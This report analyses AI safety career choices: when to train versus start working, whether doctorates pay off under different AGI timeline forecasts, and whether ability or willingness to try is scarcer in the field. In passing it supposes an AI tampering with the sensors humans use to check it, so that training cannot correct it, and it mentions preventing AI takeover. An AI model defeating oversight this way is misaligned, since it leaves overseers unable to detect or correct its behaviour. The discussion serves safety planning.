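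Irving also thinks the companies' methods could work, but he knows of no strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than their supervisors, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. At DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Resolution, Irving's organisation, is therefore using small experiments as well as theory to study problems that should appear only above human level. Proof that a method must fail would also be useful, since it would give companies a reason to abandon the method and governments a reason to slow down.

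## Starting at once or training first

Some of the most valuable early work, such as checking automated researchers or preparing a government to pause a training run, takes skills that most newcomers lack. A newcomer can start anyway and learn on the job, or train for a year or more and start later. Training first is useful only if the window for early work stays open long enough afterwards, so the choice depends mainly on how likely the window is to close in any given year and on how much more the person would achieve each year once trained.

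### A rule for one year of training

The following calculation is this report's own, not a published result. Let *h* be the chance that the window closes in a given year. Suppose someone who starts now does one unit of useful work in every year that begins with the window open. Their expected output is 1 unit this year, 1 − *h* next year, (1 − *h*)² the year after, and so on, for a total of 1/*h*.

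Someone who trains first does nothing useful this year, but 1 + *g* units in every later year that begins with the window open, where *g* is the gain from training. Their expected total is (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)/*h*. This is more than 1/*h* when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) > 1, or equivalently *g* > *h*/(1 − *h*).

If the opportunity for people to do useful safety research has a 5% chance of closing each year, a year of training is worthwhile when it raises later output by more than about 5%. The increase has to exceed 33% if the yearly chance is 25%, and 67% if it is 40%.

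Benjamin Todd writes in the 80,000 Hours primer that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is probably worthwhile. Under the rule, this is right only if *h* is below 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. At 23%, the window has an even chance of closing within a little over two and a half years. Todd instead assumed that unusually good opportunities would last another 4 to 15 years. If the window lasts exactly *N* years, a year of training must bring a gain of at least 1/(*N* − 1) to make up for the lost year, which is 33% for four years and 7% for fifteen. A 30% gain is therefore slightly too small if the window lasts four years, but large enough for nearly all of the rest of Todd's range.

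For *n* years of training, the condition becomes (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)^*n* > 1. If the person also does useful work while training, at a fraction *f* of the normal rate, the required gain shrinks by that fraction. The table applies this to the earlier short, middle and long forecasts, with closing chances of 37%, 11% and 6%.

| Forecast | Gain needed from one year | From two years | From a five-year doctorate with no useful output | From a five-year doctorate at half the normal output |
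| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 58% | 150% | 888% | 444% |
| Middle | 12% | 26% | 78% | 39% |
| Long | 6% | 12% | 33% | 17% |

Someone who gives the three forecasts equal weight needs a gain of only 11% from a year of training to justify it. Putting the average closing chance for 2027 (18%) into the formula would give about twice that. The required gain is lower because they won't do many years of work under the short forecast whether or not they train first, so most of their expected work comes in the cases where they have time to use the training. If work counts three times as much in the short case, the required gain rises to 17%.

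The rule assumes that the closing chance and leverage stay constant, and that the person finishes the training, finds a job and permanently keeps the whole gain. It also ignores what people learn by working. Todd's 30% is "relative to whatever else you would have done", which is the right comparison but easy to forget. If a year in a job would have made someone 20% more productive, a course that makes them 30% more productive leaves them only 8% more productive than the job would have. On the middle forecast, that isn't enough to justify training first.

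### Skills that AI may learn too

The gain from training may also shrink as AI improves. If it shrinks by 30% a year, then under the middle forecast a year of training must produce an initial gain of 42%, instead of 12%, to be worthwhile. The subject someone studies can therefore matter more than whether the closing chance is 6% or 11%.

In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, which advises doctoral students in economics at MIT, Andrews (2026) says that all their training will have a low return if AI becomes better than people at every intellectual task. Andrews therefore tells students who want to keep studying to ignore that case when choosing what to learn. Ignoring it makes sense when comparing two courses, but would be a mistake when deciding whether to study or work. Work finished before AI reaches that level could still change how AI turns out, while unused skills could not.

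Andrews also considers a future in which models become excellent at coding, writing and proofs but stay bad at judgement and choosing problems. The best skills to learn would then be scarce skills that models lack. Andrews already finds GPT-5.4 Pro substantially better than himself at proofs in convex analysis, and he calls auditing a model's output a core skill because it can take expertise to detect the mistakes. For AI safety, a year spent learning to find errors in AI-written research will probably stay useful for longer than a year spent learning to code experiments.

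### What a delay costs over a whole career

In an older exchange on an effective altruism forum, one participant had estimated that a year's delay reduces the lifetime impact of someone in a policy career by 10–20%. The estimate assumed that AI would arrive in about 20 years and that the person would get around four promotions before then, each tripling their impact.

Another participant objected that 20 years was most people's median estimate for when AI would arrive, which left a 50% chance that it would arrive later, when the person would be at their most productive. The participant instead assumed a 5% chance of AI each year and output that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level. On these assumptions, a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 7% more productive or leads them to a path that is 7% better.

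This is close to the simple rule, and the small difference comes from retirement. If careers never ended, delaying one by a year would reduce its expected output by exactly 5%, however fast output grew, because each year's work would come a year later, with one more year's risk that AI arrives first. But people who start late usually don't retire late, so they also lose a year of work at their peak. Assuming a career of about 40 years reproduces the forum's figure.

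The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed 5%. If the chance of the window closing is 25% instead, the same career loses 25% of its impact. The older estimate that a year's delay loses 7% assumed 20-year timelines, so it needs recalculating.

### Rising ability and falling leverage

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described a person's ability to help as a rising curve and the leverage and neglectedness of AI work as a falling one. He said the best year for impact is "where those two cross", but the crossing point depends on the units used to draw the curves. Impact in a given year is ability times leverage times the chance that the window is still open, so it peaks when ability stops growing fast enough to offset the fall in the other two.

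Suppose a newcomer's ability grows by 50% in the first year, then by 40%, 30% and 20%. If leverage falls by 15% a year and the window for this work has an 11% chance of closing each year, the same work loses about 24% of its expected value annually. Ability has to grow by 32% a year to offset that loss. Expected yearly impact starts at 1, rises to 1.13 and then 1.20, and falls to 1.18 and 1.07. This person's best year comes two years from now, so a plan that peaks in ten years would be far too slow.

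Todd argues that betting on a later date sometimes makes sense because an official who has spent ten years reaching an influential post may be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. On the middle forecast, the window has a 31% chance of still being open after ten years, so with a tenfold increase, the official's expected impact that year is about three times what the graduate could achieve today. On the short forecast, the chance is 1%, so the expected impact is only a tenth of what the graduate could achieve today.

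But most people who join a government never reach such a post. If one in ten does, and the others remain as useful as a new graduate, the average increase in usefulness is 1.9-fold rather than tenfold. Even on the middle forecast, a year of work in year ten is then worth only 0.6 of a year today. Betting on a long career makes sense for people who are unusually likely to be promoted, or who would do useful work on the way up.

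### When the important decisions happen

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin argues that career plans should depend on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than on when AI reaches a given level. People have probably already made some of these decisions, and they will make others after AI can do all AI research. Levin calls the share of these decisions that falls in a given period that period's *decision importance*.

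Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the person can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the impact equals seven years without the degree, so both options have the same total impact.

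Levin then uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts imply roughly even odds of fully automated AI research by March 2031. But Greenblatt assigns only 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, with 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. If work counts in proportion to the importance of its period, starting now is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points through 2036, and taking the degree first is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

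Finally, Levin counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–36, because the problem is more neglected now and it is clearer how to help. Work after 2036 counts a third as much. After rescaling to 100%, the period before 2029 accounts for 44%, and the degree comes out much worse than starting at once.

| Method | Starting now | Degree first | Gain at which they tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
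| AI arrives at the end of 2033 | 7 | 7 | 40% |
| Decision importance | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| Decision importance weighted by leverage | 87 | 60 | about 100% |

The comparison depends on the multiplier of three, which has a weak basis. Levin took it from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and says it may be totally wrong. But starting at once is better than doing the degree first with any multiplier above 1.2. Forethought's estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027 would reduce the multiplier to between 2 and 2.3, which is still above 1.2.

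Levin's method also assumes that work affects only decisions made in the same period. A law drafted in 2028 may shape decisions in 2033, which is another reason to start now. But if a third of the pre-2029 importance belongs to decisions that people have already made, the gain needed with leverage falls from 100% to 67%. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's program and will probably not go back.

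Whether to train first also depends on which problem someone would work on. Forethought thinks that work on preventing an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes automated within 2 to 10 years. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing a few people from seizing power, it favours scenarios where that automation is more than ten years away. Someone drawn to the second kind of work therefore has more reason to train for longer.

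### Planning for one date

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* recommends a simpler exercise. A person writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, then makes a plan for each date as if it were certain. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply that by the probability of the plan's date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

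This calculation corrects the common mistake of planning for the most likely date of AI's arrival even if one could do little by then. In a similar calculation on a forum, a first-year student estimated that starting research immediately would have 5 units of impact if AI came soon and 2 if it took longer. Staying at university to build foundations would have 0 if AI came soon and 50 if it took longer. With these estimates, the student would need to be about 91% sure of early AI to prefer starting immediately. But the 50 is a guess, and if it were 5, the threshold would drop to 38%.

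The exercise can also lead to a bad choice, because it counts each plan's effect only at the AGI date that plan is designed for. Suppose the chances of early, middle and late AGI are 30%, 40% and 30%.

| Plan | Impact if early | If middle | If late | Score in the exercise | Expected impact across all dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed at early AGI | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Aimed at middle AGI | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
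| Aimed at late AGI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The exercise picks the plan for late AGI, which is the worst of the three once every date is counted. Scoring each plan under every date is better and takes only a few more guesses. Another flaw, which one commenter on the post pointed out, is that someone who pretends to be certain of a date sees no value in a job that would teach them more about timelines or their own abilities. Another commenter thought newcomers overestimate how many years they need. This commenter had seen a few people make useful contributions within their first year, although these people generally had a background in AI.

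### The dispute about doctorates

Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that a person's fit for a particular doctorate matters far more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. At the time, the median prediction for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027. Lawsen calculated that starting work six years later would still preserve 45% of a career's value, even if all work after AGI was worthless. A doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would therefore be worth doing.

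On today's forecasts, someone who delays six years keeps 71% of their career's value in the long case, 50% in the middle case and 6% in the short case. The benefit of a good supervisor might easily outweigh the difference between 71% and 50%. But 50% is about eight times 6%, so Lawsen's conclusion fails for anyone who believes the short forecast. A commenter argued in 2023 that as timelines shorten, fewer people should do doctorates, and those who do should be a better fit.

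Lawsen also argues, more convincingly, that a doctorate is closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school, and that students sometimes do important research during it. Collin Burns, for example, produced an influential paper on AI safety in the second year of his doctorate. A student who works on safety at half the rate of a full-time researcher needs half the gain from the doctorate. On the middle forecast, the gain needed from a five-year doctorate falls from 78% to 39%, which a good programme could plausibly provide. A student whose supervisor wants papers on something else loses this advantage.

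In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend doctorates mainly for future research leads, who come up with research agendas and decide how to respond to results. They think learning to do this takes about five years. They consider a doctorate unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much more worthwhile if it is ten years away. Ord's *Broad timelines* gives a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. At those odds, a five-year doctorate that produced no useful work along the way would need to increase a researcher's later impact by just 25% to make up for the risk that AI arrives first.

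The case for learning research through a doctorate depends on mentors. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often see within minutes that it won't work. A student who brings a mentor an idea every week therefore gets far more feedback than someone working alone. Gleave and colleagues advise people who want to carry out experiments, rather than direct them, to skip the doctorate and become engineers on a strong team. They also admit that a doctorate does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety.

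*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, disputes the claim about feedback. Students may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who doesn't know their topic, and then wait months to learn whether a paper succeeded. They also lack the computing power and access to models that much safety research requires, and most of their papers have no effect on the world. The lead interpretability researchers at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees. The post still accepts that a doctorate is a good way to develop research taste, and a reasonable choice for people who can't get a safety job.

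These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, which the unhappy student probably had. The accounts differ in how much the mentor could teach the student. Both also recommend questioning a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. Someone should usually choose a supervisor who works on safety in a less famous department over an indifferent supervisor in a famous one.

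A safety organisation that turns down one applicant will probably hire another who cares about safety, while a doctoral place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in it. This strengthens the case for a doctorate, but only for people who use it to work on safety.

*On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, September 2026) defends doctorates against newer worries, such as students' fear that AI will do their work better next year. Phillip Isola, who supervises AI students at MIT, replies that next year's progress might depend on the work they do this year. He also thinks a five-year programme suits a changing world, because a student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and they can move when it moves. The first argument is weak for an individual student, since AI progress rarely depends on one thesis. The second is better, provided that the supervisor and the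 funding allow a change of topic.

A student can also leave. The person who quit in Germany had planned from the start to reconsider later, and found that this made the decision easier. If AI research is automated in 2028, a student who reviews the plan every year will have lost one or two years instead of five. Joining a doctoral programme at short notice is much harder than leaving one, so uncertainty about timelines is a reason to accept a good place, as long as the student really would leave.

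### A student, a postdoc and a professor

80,000 Hours advises people under 24 to focus more on building career capital and people over 30 to focus more on using the skills they have. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. Age is a rough guide to how much someone gains from training and how much useful work they give up to get it, but estimates of these for the individual should override it.

**A 20-year-old with two years of university left** usually gives up little by staying. To make up for the delay, those two years would have to raise later output by 150% on the short forecast and by 26% on the middle forecast. A student who can't yet do the work could easily improve by more than 150%. *College life with short AGI timelines* says students with a full-time safety job should leave, but expresses hesitation about leaving to study alone and look for work. About ten students in Boston have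 left or taken leave over AGI in the past three years.

The rule compares training with working, but someone without a job has no work to give up. Two more years at university followed by a five-year doctorate are harder to justify. Work done after those seven years would keep 45% of its value on the middle forecast and only 4% on the short one. The student can finish the degree, do some safety research alongside it and decide about the doctorate in 2028, when the forecasts should be clearer.

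**A 28-year-old postdoctoral researcher in physics** already knows how to do research and mostly needs to learn about AI. Three months of full-time study needs to bring a gain of only 12% under the short forecast and 3% under the middle one, so brief retraining, perhaps on a fellowship, is almost always worth it. A full year needs to bring a gain of 58% under the short forecast. This is plausible for a theorist who wants to run experiments on large models and has never trained one, but unlikely for someone who already writes machine learning code and mainly wants to feel ready.

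The danger at this age is staying on the usual career path. Sohl-Dickstein quotes a student who expects AGI in three years and plans to finish a doctorate in two, take a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. By that forecast, AGI would arrive before the faculty job. The plan makes sense only if the research is worth doing for its own sake, or if the student doesn't fully believe the forecast.

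A senior professor or official usually gains the least from training and gives up the most to do it. On both the short and middle forecasts, a course that makes an experienced official 10% more effective isn't worth a year away from work. Approaching retirement raises the gain needed to justify that year, from 12% to 19% on the middle forecast for someone with ten working years left.

A topology professor is a harder case, because they can be senior in mathematics and a beginner in AI safety. They may have a lot to learn, but their reputation, students and experience of judging research are useful immediately. They can learn by running a joint project with a machine learning researcher, and keep their post while they find out whether they are good at safety research. An official who already advises ministers should normally stay in the job and study in the evenings, since in a year away they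 could miss the one decision they could have influenced.

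## Whether ability or willingness to try is scarcer

A topology professor could be useful to AI safety fairly quickly, but most never consider moving into the field. The field may therefore be small because able people don't try. It may also achieve too little because few of those who do try are able enough. A fairly able newcomer can add a lot by starting if the field mainly lacks people willing to try, but might work hard for years and add nothing if it mainly lacks rare ability.

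### The first-filter claim

The weak version of the first-filter claim is that most able people never attempt the problem. The mathematician Richard Hamming made a similar complaint about science in general in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. At Bell Labs, he used to eat lunch with the chemists, and he asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which of these they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were working on something they didn't think was important, and after that they no longer welcomed him at their table.

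Hamming counted a problem as important only if there was a way to attack it, a condition people often forget. He therefore excluded time travel and antigravity. By his standard, a mathematician who looks hard at alignment, finds no way to attack it and goes back to topology has made a reasonable choice.

In *The First Filter* (2022), Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, argues that even people who care about the problem mostly fail to aim at it. They have to feel responsible for solving it, and then go beyond the methods of the field they trained in. Conjecture thinks most fail at the second step because they treat alignment like a normal problem in an established science. A statistician, for example, might spend two years improving estimates of a model's error rate on familiar data, when the danger comes from situations unlike anything in the data. Even people who find a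 new approach can become so attached to it that they stop questioning it.

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, written after about a decade of work on these problems, is harsher. It compares solving them to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. The mathematical study of idealised agents, known as *agent foundations*, is more like the early mathematics that led to calculus, which is relevant but far too slow.

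Conjecture offers no examples or numbers to support its claim, which would be hard to test because someone who uses their old field's methods out of habit looks much like someone who chose them after thinking about it. Old habits can also help. A cryptographer who automatically assumes a clever adversary may be better prepared for a deceptive AI than someone without such habits.

### How many people are trying

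The most recent full headcount supports the weak version. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from a total of 400 in 2022. By the same author's rough comparison, about 3,000 researchers work on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which is about five times the number of technical AI safety staff.

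These figures are rough guesses, which the author made after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The technical count includes only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it misses people who work on safety part-time. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number was probably still 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

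The non-technical figure, by contrast, is probably too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre's staff, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes some of the difficulties a contractor had when he or she tried to map the whole field again in spring 2026 for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a careless count would include him four times. A fellowship for young researchers devoted only an estimated 10–25% of its effort to AI.

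Even if all these errors pointed the same way, the field would still be tiny compared with the number of people who could attempt the work. But the weak claim, that most people who could try don't, is true of almost any problem, including curing malaria, and it doesn't show that the people who stay away would be good at AI safety.

Assessing the strong version requires counting the people who work on the right problems, and that count depends more on how those problems are defined than on the data. In June 2026, two AI safety researchers posted *PSA* to correct the assumption that much of the field works directly on aligning superintelligence. They knew of only a few groups that did: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They left out people who test models for dangerous abilities, work on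 policy, or design safeguards for models that may be misaligned. They did not call this other work a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

One commenter estimated in a reply that "a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, counting research on supervising models, on how training carries over to new situations, and on what happens inside neural networks. The commenter thought highly of ARC's work, but expected many lessons from current models to remain useful as AI becomes more powerful. Another commenter found the original list inconsistent because it included work on *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges, although debate wouldn't work at every level of capability either.

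| Who counts | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| ARC and the active groups that the 2025 headcount lists under agent foundations | 12 |
| People doing direct alignment work, including on current models | A few hundred |
| All technical AI safety staff in 2025 | 600, or 900–1,200 after correcting for a likely undercount |
| Technical and non-technical staff in 2025 | 1,100 |
| People working full time on the risks of AGI, according to 80,000 Hours | A few thousand |

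Supporters of the strong version can cite the first row, which covers only 2% of technical staff, as evidence that almost everyone has fallen back on familiar work. The person who replied to *PSA* would see the same figure as a sensible division of labour. The numbers can't show which reading is right, because someone has to decide which work helps before counting the people who do it.

Willingness to try is not scarce, at least among newcomers. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* mentions 1,300 applicants for the 2026 winter fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy institute that had about 40 staff in the 2025 headcount. AI safety fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the headcount for the entire field a year earlier. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lacked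 senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. It also found that AI was raising the standard people have to meet.

This evidence makes the first-filter claim much more convincing for senior people than for students. A professor who has supervised 20 doctoral students could learn the subject and help relieve the shortage of mentors, while another enthusiastic graduate would add to the queue for mentors unless they are unusually good.

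### The case that ability is scarcer

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field drifts towards easy problems even when people start with good intentions. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

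A field can drift toward easy problems even if all its researchers are hardworking and honest. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. If half of those on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones give up each year, about 13 people remain on hard problems and 73 on easy ones after three years. About 15% of the remaining researchers then work on hard problems, down from half at the start. As Wentworth acknowledges, the same drift would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

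Wentworth's third character, Carol, shows how this can happen in one person's thinking. She is also working on eliciting latent knowledge when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Training couldn't correct the tampering if nobody could detect it. She wonders for a few seconds whether a solution could work without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by reasoning that her work will help near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

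Wentworth thinks Carol stops trying because she sees no way to make progress, and that people with more ability would see one. If so, her stopping is weaker evidence for the strong first-filter claim than it seems. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He blames the shortage of such people on the field's recruitment, which has relied heavily on university effective altruism clubs and so has mostly attracted ordinary science and engineering students. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field didn't draw them into easier work.

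His main evidence about physicists is weaker than his account of selection. He says that many of the kind of people who attended ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, saw ways to attack the hard problems and were making progress. But physicists who looked at alignment and saw no way to make progress would probably not have gone to the conference. He describes the same selection effect in the rest of the field. He also assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

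Some people put the threshold of ability much higher. They argue that progress on alignment takes more brainpower than progress towards AGI, because alignment research is much harder to check. One researcher who holds this view says they are very clever but not clever enough to get started, and that the same is true of even cleverer colleagues.

This testimony is honest, but we would also expect a few people to fail if the problem needed a different approach or more time. Another researcher objected that the ability an individual needs to work on a problem is weak evidence of how hard it is for society to solve. Newton's and Maxwell's discoveries probably required rarer ability than good steam engines and rockets did, yet the machines took more labour and frustration. If alignment resembles rocketry, many good engineers could solve it together. The first researcher guessed that it resembles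 both rocketry and the scientific discoveries.

Commenters on *PSA* disagreed about much the same thing. One argued that nearly every science began with trial and error and a narrow understanding, and that alignment is developing in the same way. Others gave the counterexamples of general relativity, which Einstein worked out mostly from principles, and stealth aircraft, whose shape reduced their radar signature far more than new materials did. The history of nuclear reactors partly supports both sides, because physicists understood chain reactions before they built the first working reactor but had to measure the quantities they needed. I think the reactor is the best comparison for current alignment work, and it suggests a need for both theorists and a larger number of careful experimenters. The comparison fails if we can't recover from the first serious mistake, because trial and error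 is then too dangerous.

Some people in the field fear that newcomers lack *strategic judgment*, the ability to tell which work reduces the danger and which makes it worse. This may be a bigger concern than technical ability. They think the people who foresaw the risk early had better judgment than average, so the average falls as the field grows. For instance, solving a problem that company leaders already recognise may mainly help them release a dangerous model sooner, while problems they don't notice remain. One person in this debate thought this point was obvious in hindsight, yet nobody had written it up clearly until late 2025.

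The usual reply is that large organisations already let a few people with good judgment direct many with technical skill. That works if the people in charge have good judgment, but those who worry about judgment doubt that even the field's founders had enough. A few people can also do enough harm to outweigh the good done by many others. If 90 of 100 recruits each do one unit of good, and the other ten each do ten units of harm by speeding up AI, the group does 90 units of good and 100 of harm.

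### Enhancing human intelligence

People who believe in a very high threshold sometimes conclude that the best investment is to make humans more intelligent, for example through genetic modification. They don't expect enhanced people to keep up with superintelligence, so they want governments to halt AGI research to give those people time to solve alignment. They also hope enhanced people would advance medicine and technology quickly enough to weaken one of the main arguments for building AGI.

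The proposal is consistent, but it depends almost entirely on the halt. A child conceived in early 2027 would be about 20 in 2047. Based on the annual closing chances from the earlier forecasts, the chance that the window stays open for 20 years is 31% on the long forecast, 10% on the middle one and about 1 in 10,000 on the short one. Enhancing adults, for example by connecting devices to their brains, would be faster but would require human experiments that regulators might forbid.

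A biologist who expects a long pause, or thinks they can help bring one about, could reasonably choose this work. Its supporters say it has few researchers and could also use mathematicians. Anyone who expects AI companies to continue at their present pace has little reason to choose it over helping to secure a pause.

### How well ability predicts research output

Research output is uneven. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka observed that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*². For every 100 people with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten write about 45% of all papers.

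Those 6% don't necessarily have rare natural gifts. Early success brings funding, students and better colleagues, which all lead to more papers. To separate the effect of ability from the effect of early success, researchers need to measure ability before people's careers begin.

*Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, found that each additional point, out of 42, at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers in later life and 4.5% more citations. Ten extra points therefore correspond to about 29% more papers and 55% more citations. This is a substantial difference among teenagers who were all exceptional, so ability clearly doesn't stop mattering above some modest level.

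Opportunity also mattered a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than equally high scorers from rich countries, about the gap expected from a 16-point difference on the exam. Evidently many people who are able to do research never get the chance, which supports a version of the first-filter claim in which circumstances do much of the filtering.

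An average gain per point is also no evidence of a sharp threshold. But mathematics has many problems at every level of difficulty, so a weaker mathematician can still publish something. If only a few hard problems matter in alignment, a small difference in ability could determine whether someone contributes anything. An Olympiad score is also a poor measure of research taste.

### Why able people don't try

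An academic mathematician who now encourages colleagues to work on AI safety sees in them something like *learned helplessness*, which is giving up after effort has repeatedly made no difference. The mathematician blames their training, which teaches them to act only within a narrow subject, and compares it to wearing heavy weights for years. People who take the weights off can do remarkably well, the mathematician thinks, because acting effectively in the wider world takes practice but is easier to learn than algebraic geometry. This may be too optimistic, since AI safety organisations report a shortage of people who can manage others and communicate well.

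Self-doubt keeps other people away. In 1978 the psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described high-achieving women who believed they had fooled everyone about their ability, and later researchers found the same feelings in men. Tsimerman's doubts continued after he wrote a strong dissertation. Publicising a high threshold may therefore deter an anxious physicist who is well above it without deterring an overconfident student who is far below it.

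Working on AI safety can also hurt a person's career. *Abstract advice* warns that the most important alignment problems tend to be hard to explain, so people who work on them find it harder to get funding, posts, mentors and collaborators. It suggests doing some more conventional work alongside them. It also says that openly declining to work on these problems for career reasons is better than taking a loosely related job and persuading oneself that it addresses them. A mathematician who is still trying to get tenure has an especially good reason to decline.

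Many people have never been seriously invited to work on AI safety. If Wentworth is right that recruiters relied on student clubs, few of them were talking to professors. The mathematician whose private conversations persuaded about 20 people to take AI catastrophe seriously relied on existing friendships, and expects this to work less well with acquaintances. Recruiters have started to search more widely. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes Impact Academy, which helps experienced professionals move into AI safety from unrelated jobs. The contractor thought bringing in a lawyer or an actuary was a great idea but hard to do.

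Of these explanations, the lack of an invitation is the easiest to test. Someone could contact 200 randomly chosen senior physicists, offer half of them a paid month with an alignment team, and see how many in each half were working on AI safety two years later. If hardly any of those invited stayed in the field, that would count against the weak version as a guide to recruitment, because the lack of an invitation would not have been the main obstacle.

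### Multiplying the chances

The two sides disagree less once their claims are put into the same calculation. A person's chance of making an important contribution is the chance that they try, times the chance that they stay on the right problem if they try, times the chance that they succeed if they stay. The weak first-filter claim is about the chance of trying, while the strong version and Wentworth's selection model are about the chance of staying on the right problem. The threshold view is mainly about the chance of succeeding.

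A hypothetical comparison is between a brilliant number theorist who has never thought about AI safety and a competent engineer who already wants to move into the field.

| Person | Tries | Stays on the right problem | Succeeds | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number theorist, never asked | 2% | 30% | 10% | 0.06% |
| Number theorist, after a serious invitation | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
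| Engineer | 90% | 30% | 1% | 0.27% |

Before anyone invites the number theorist, the engineer is more than four times as likely to contribute, despite being a tenth as likely to succeed at the work. After an invitation, the number theorist is more than twice as likely to contribute as the engineer. A recruiter with these estimates should therefore spend time on the number theorist, even though most invitations like this will fail.

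The calculation is different for the people themselves, because each can decide whether to try. For someone who does, the probability of trying becomes 100%, which leaves the number theorist with a 3% chance of success and the engineer with 0.3%. Most able people never try, which is a reason to think the field is neglected, but it doesn't make any particular person more likely to succeed. Someone who has already decided to start is also no more willing than the thousands of others who have applied.

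The three chances also affect one another. If Wentworth is right, people who see footholds are more likely to stay on hard problems. Suppose the number theorist has a 60% chance of staying and the engineer 10%. Their overall chances, if they try, become 6% and 0.1%, so the gap grows from tenfold to sixtyfold. The physicist William Shockley used similar reasoning in 1957 to explain why a few researchers publish so much more than others. He listed eight requirements for publishing a paper, including finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Someone 50% better at all eight would be about 25 times as productive, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

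Ability can also make people more likely to try, as when early success gives someone the confidence to take on a harder problem. But it can make them less likely to, because the most able people have the most to give up and usually have other good problems to work on.

The product leaves out harm. Suppose the number theorist decides to try, with the original 3% chance of making an important contribution and a 5% chance of speeding up dangerous AI enough to cancel out such a contribution. On average, the attempt then does more harm than good. Doubling their chance of success to 6% would make it slightly worthwhile, but removing the risk of harm would help more, and that may only require them to turn down a job that would speed up dangerous AI.

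## Testing your fit, and the odds of getting in

The number theorist's 3% chance of success and the engineer's 0.3% were guesses. Someone actually making this choice can replace such guesses with evidence in a few months, working mostly in the evenings, and should do so before quitting a job.

### The steps and the time they take

80,000 Hours recommends 20 to 200 hours of reading and conversations, which would take between two weeks and five months at ten hours a week. In a May interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd suggests starting with 11 essential readings and a course from BlueDot, which introduces newcomers to AI risk. He then suggests asking people at target organisations how someone with your skills might help, and what you could do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. The second question is more useful, because strangers often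 answer the first with polite encouragement.

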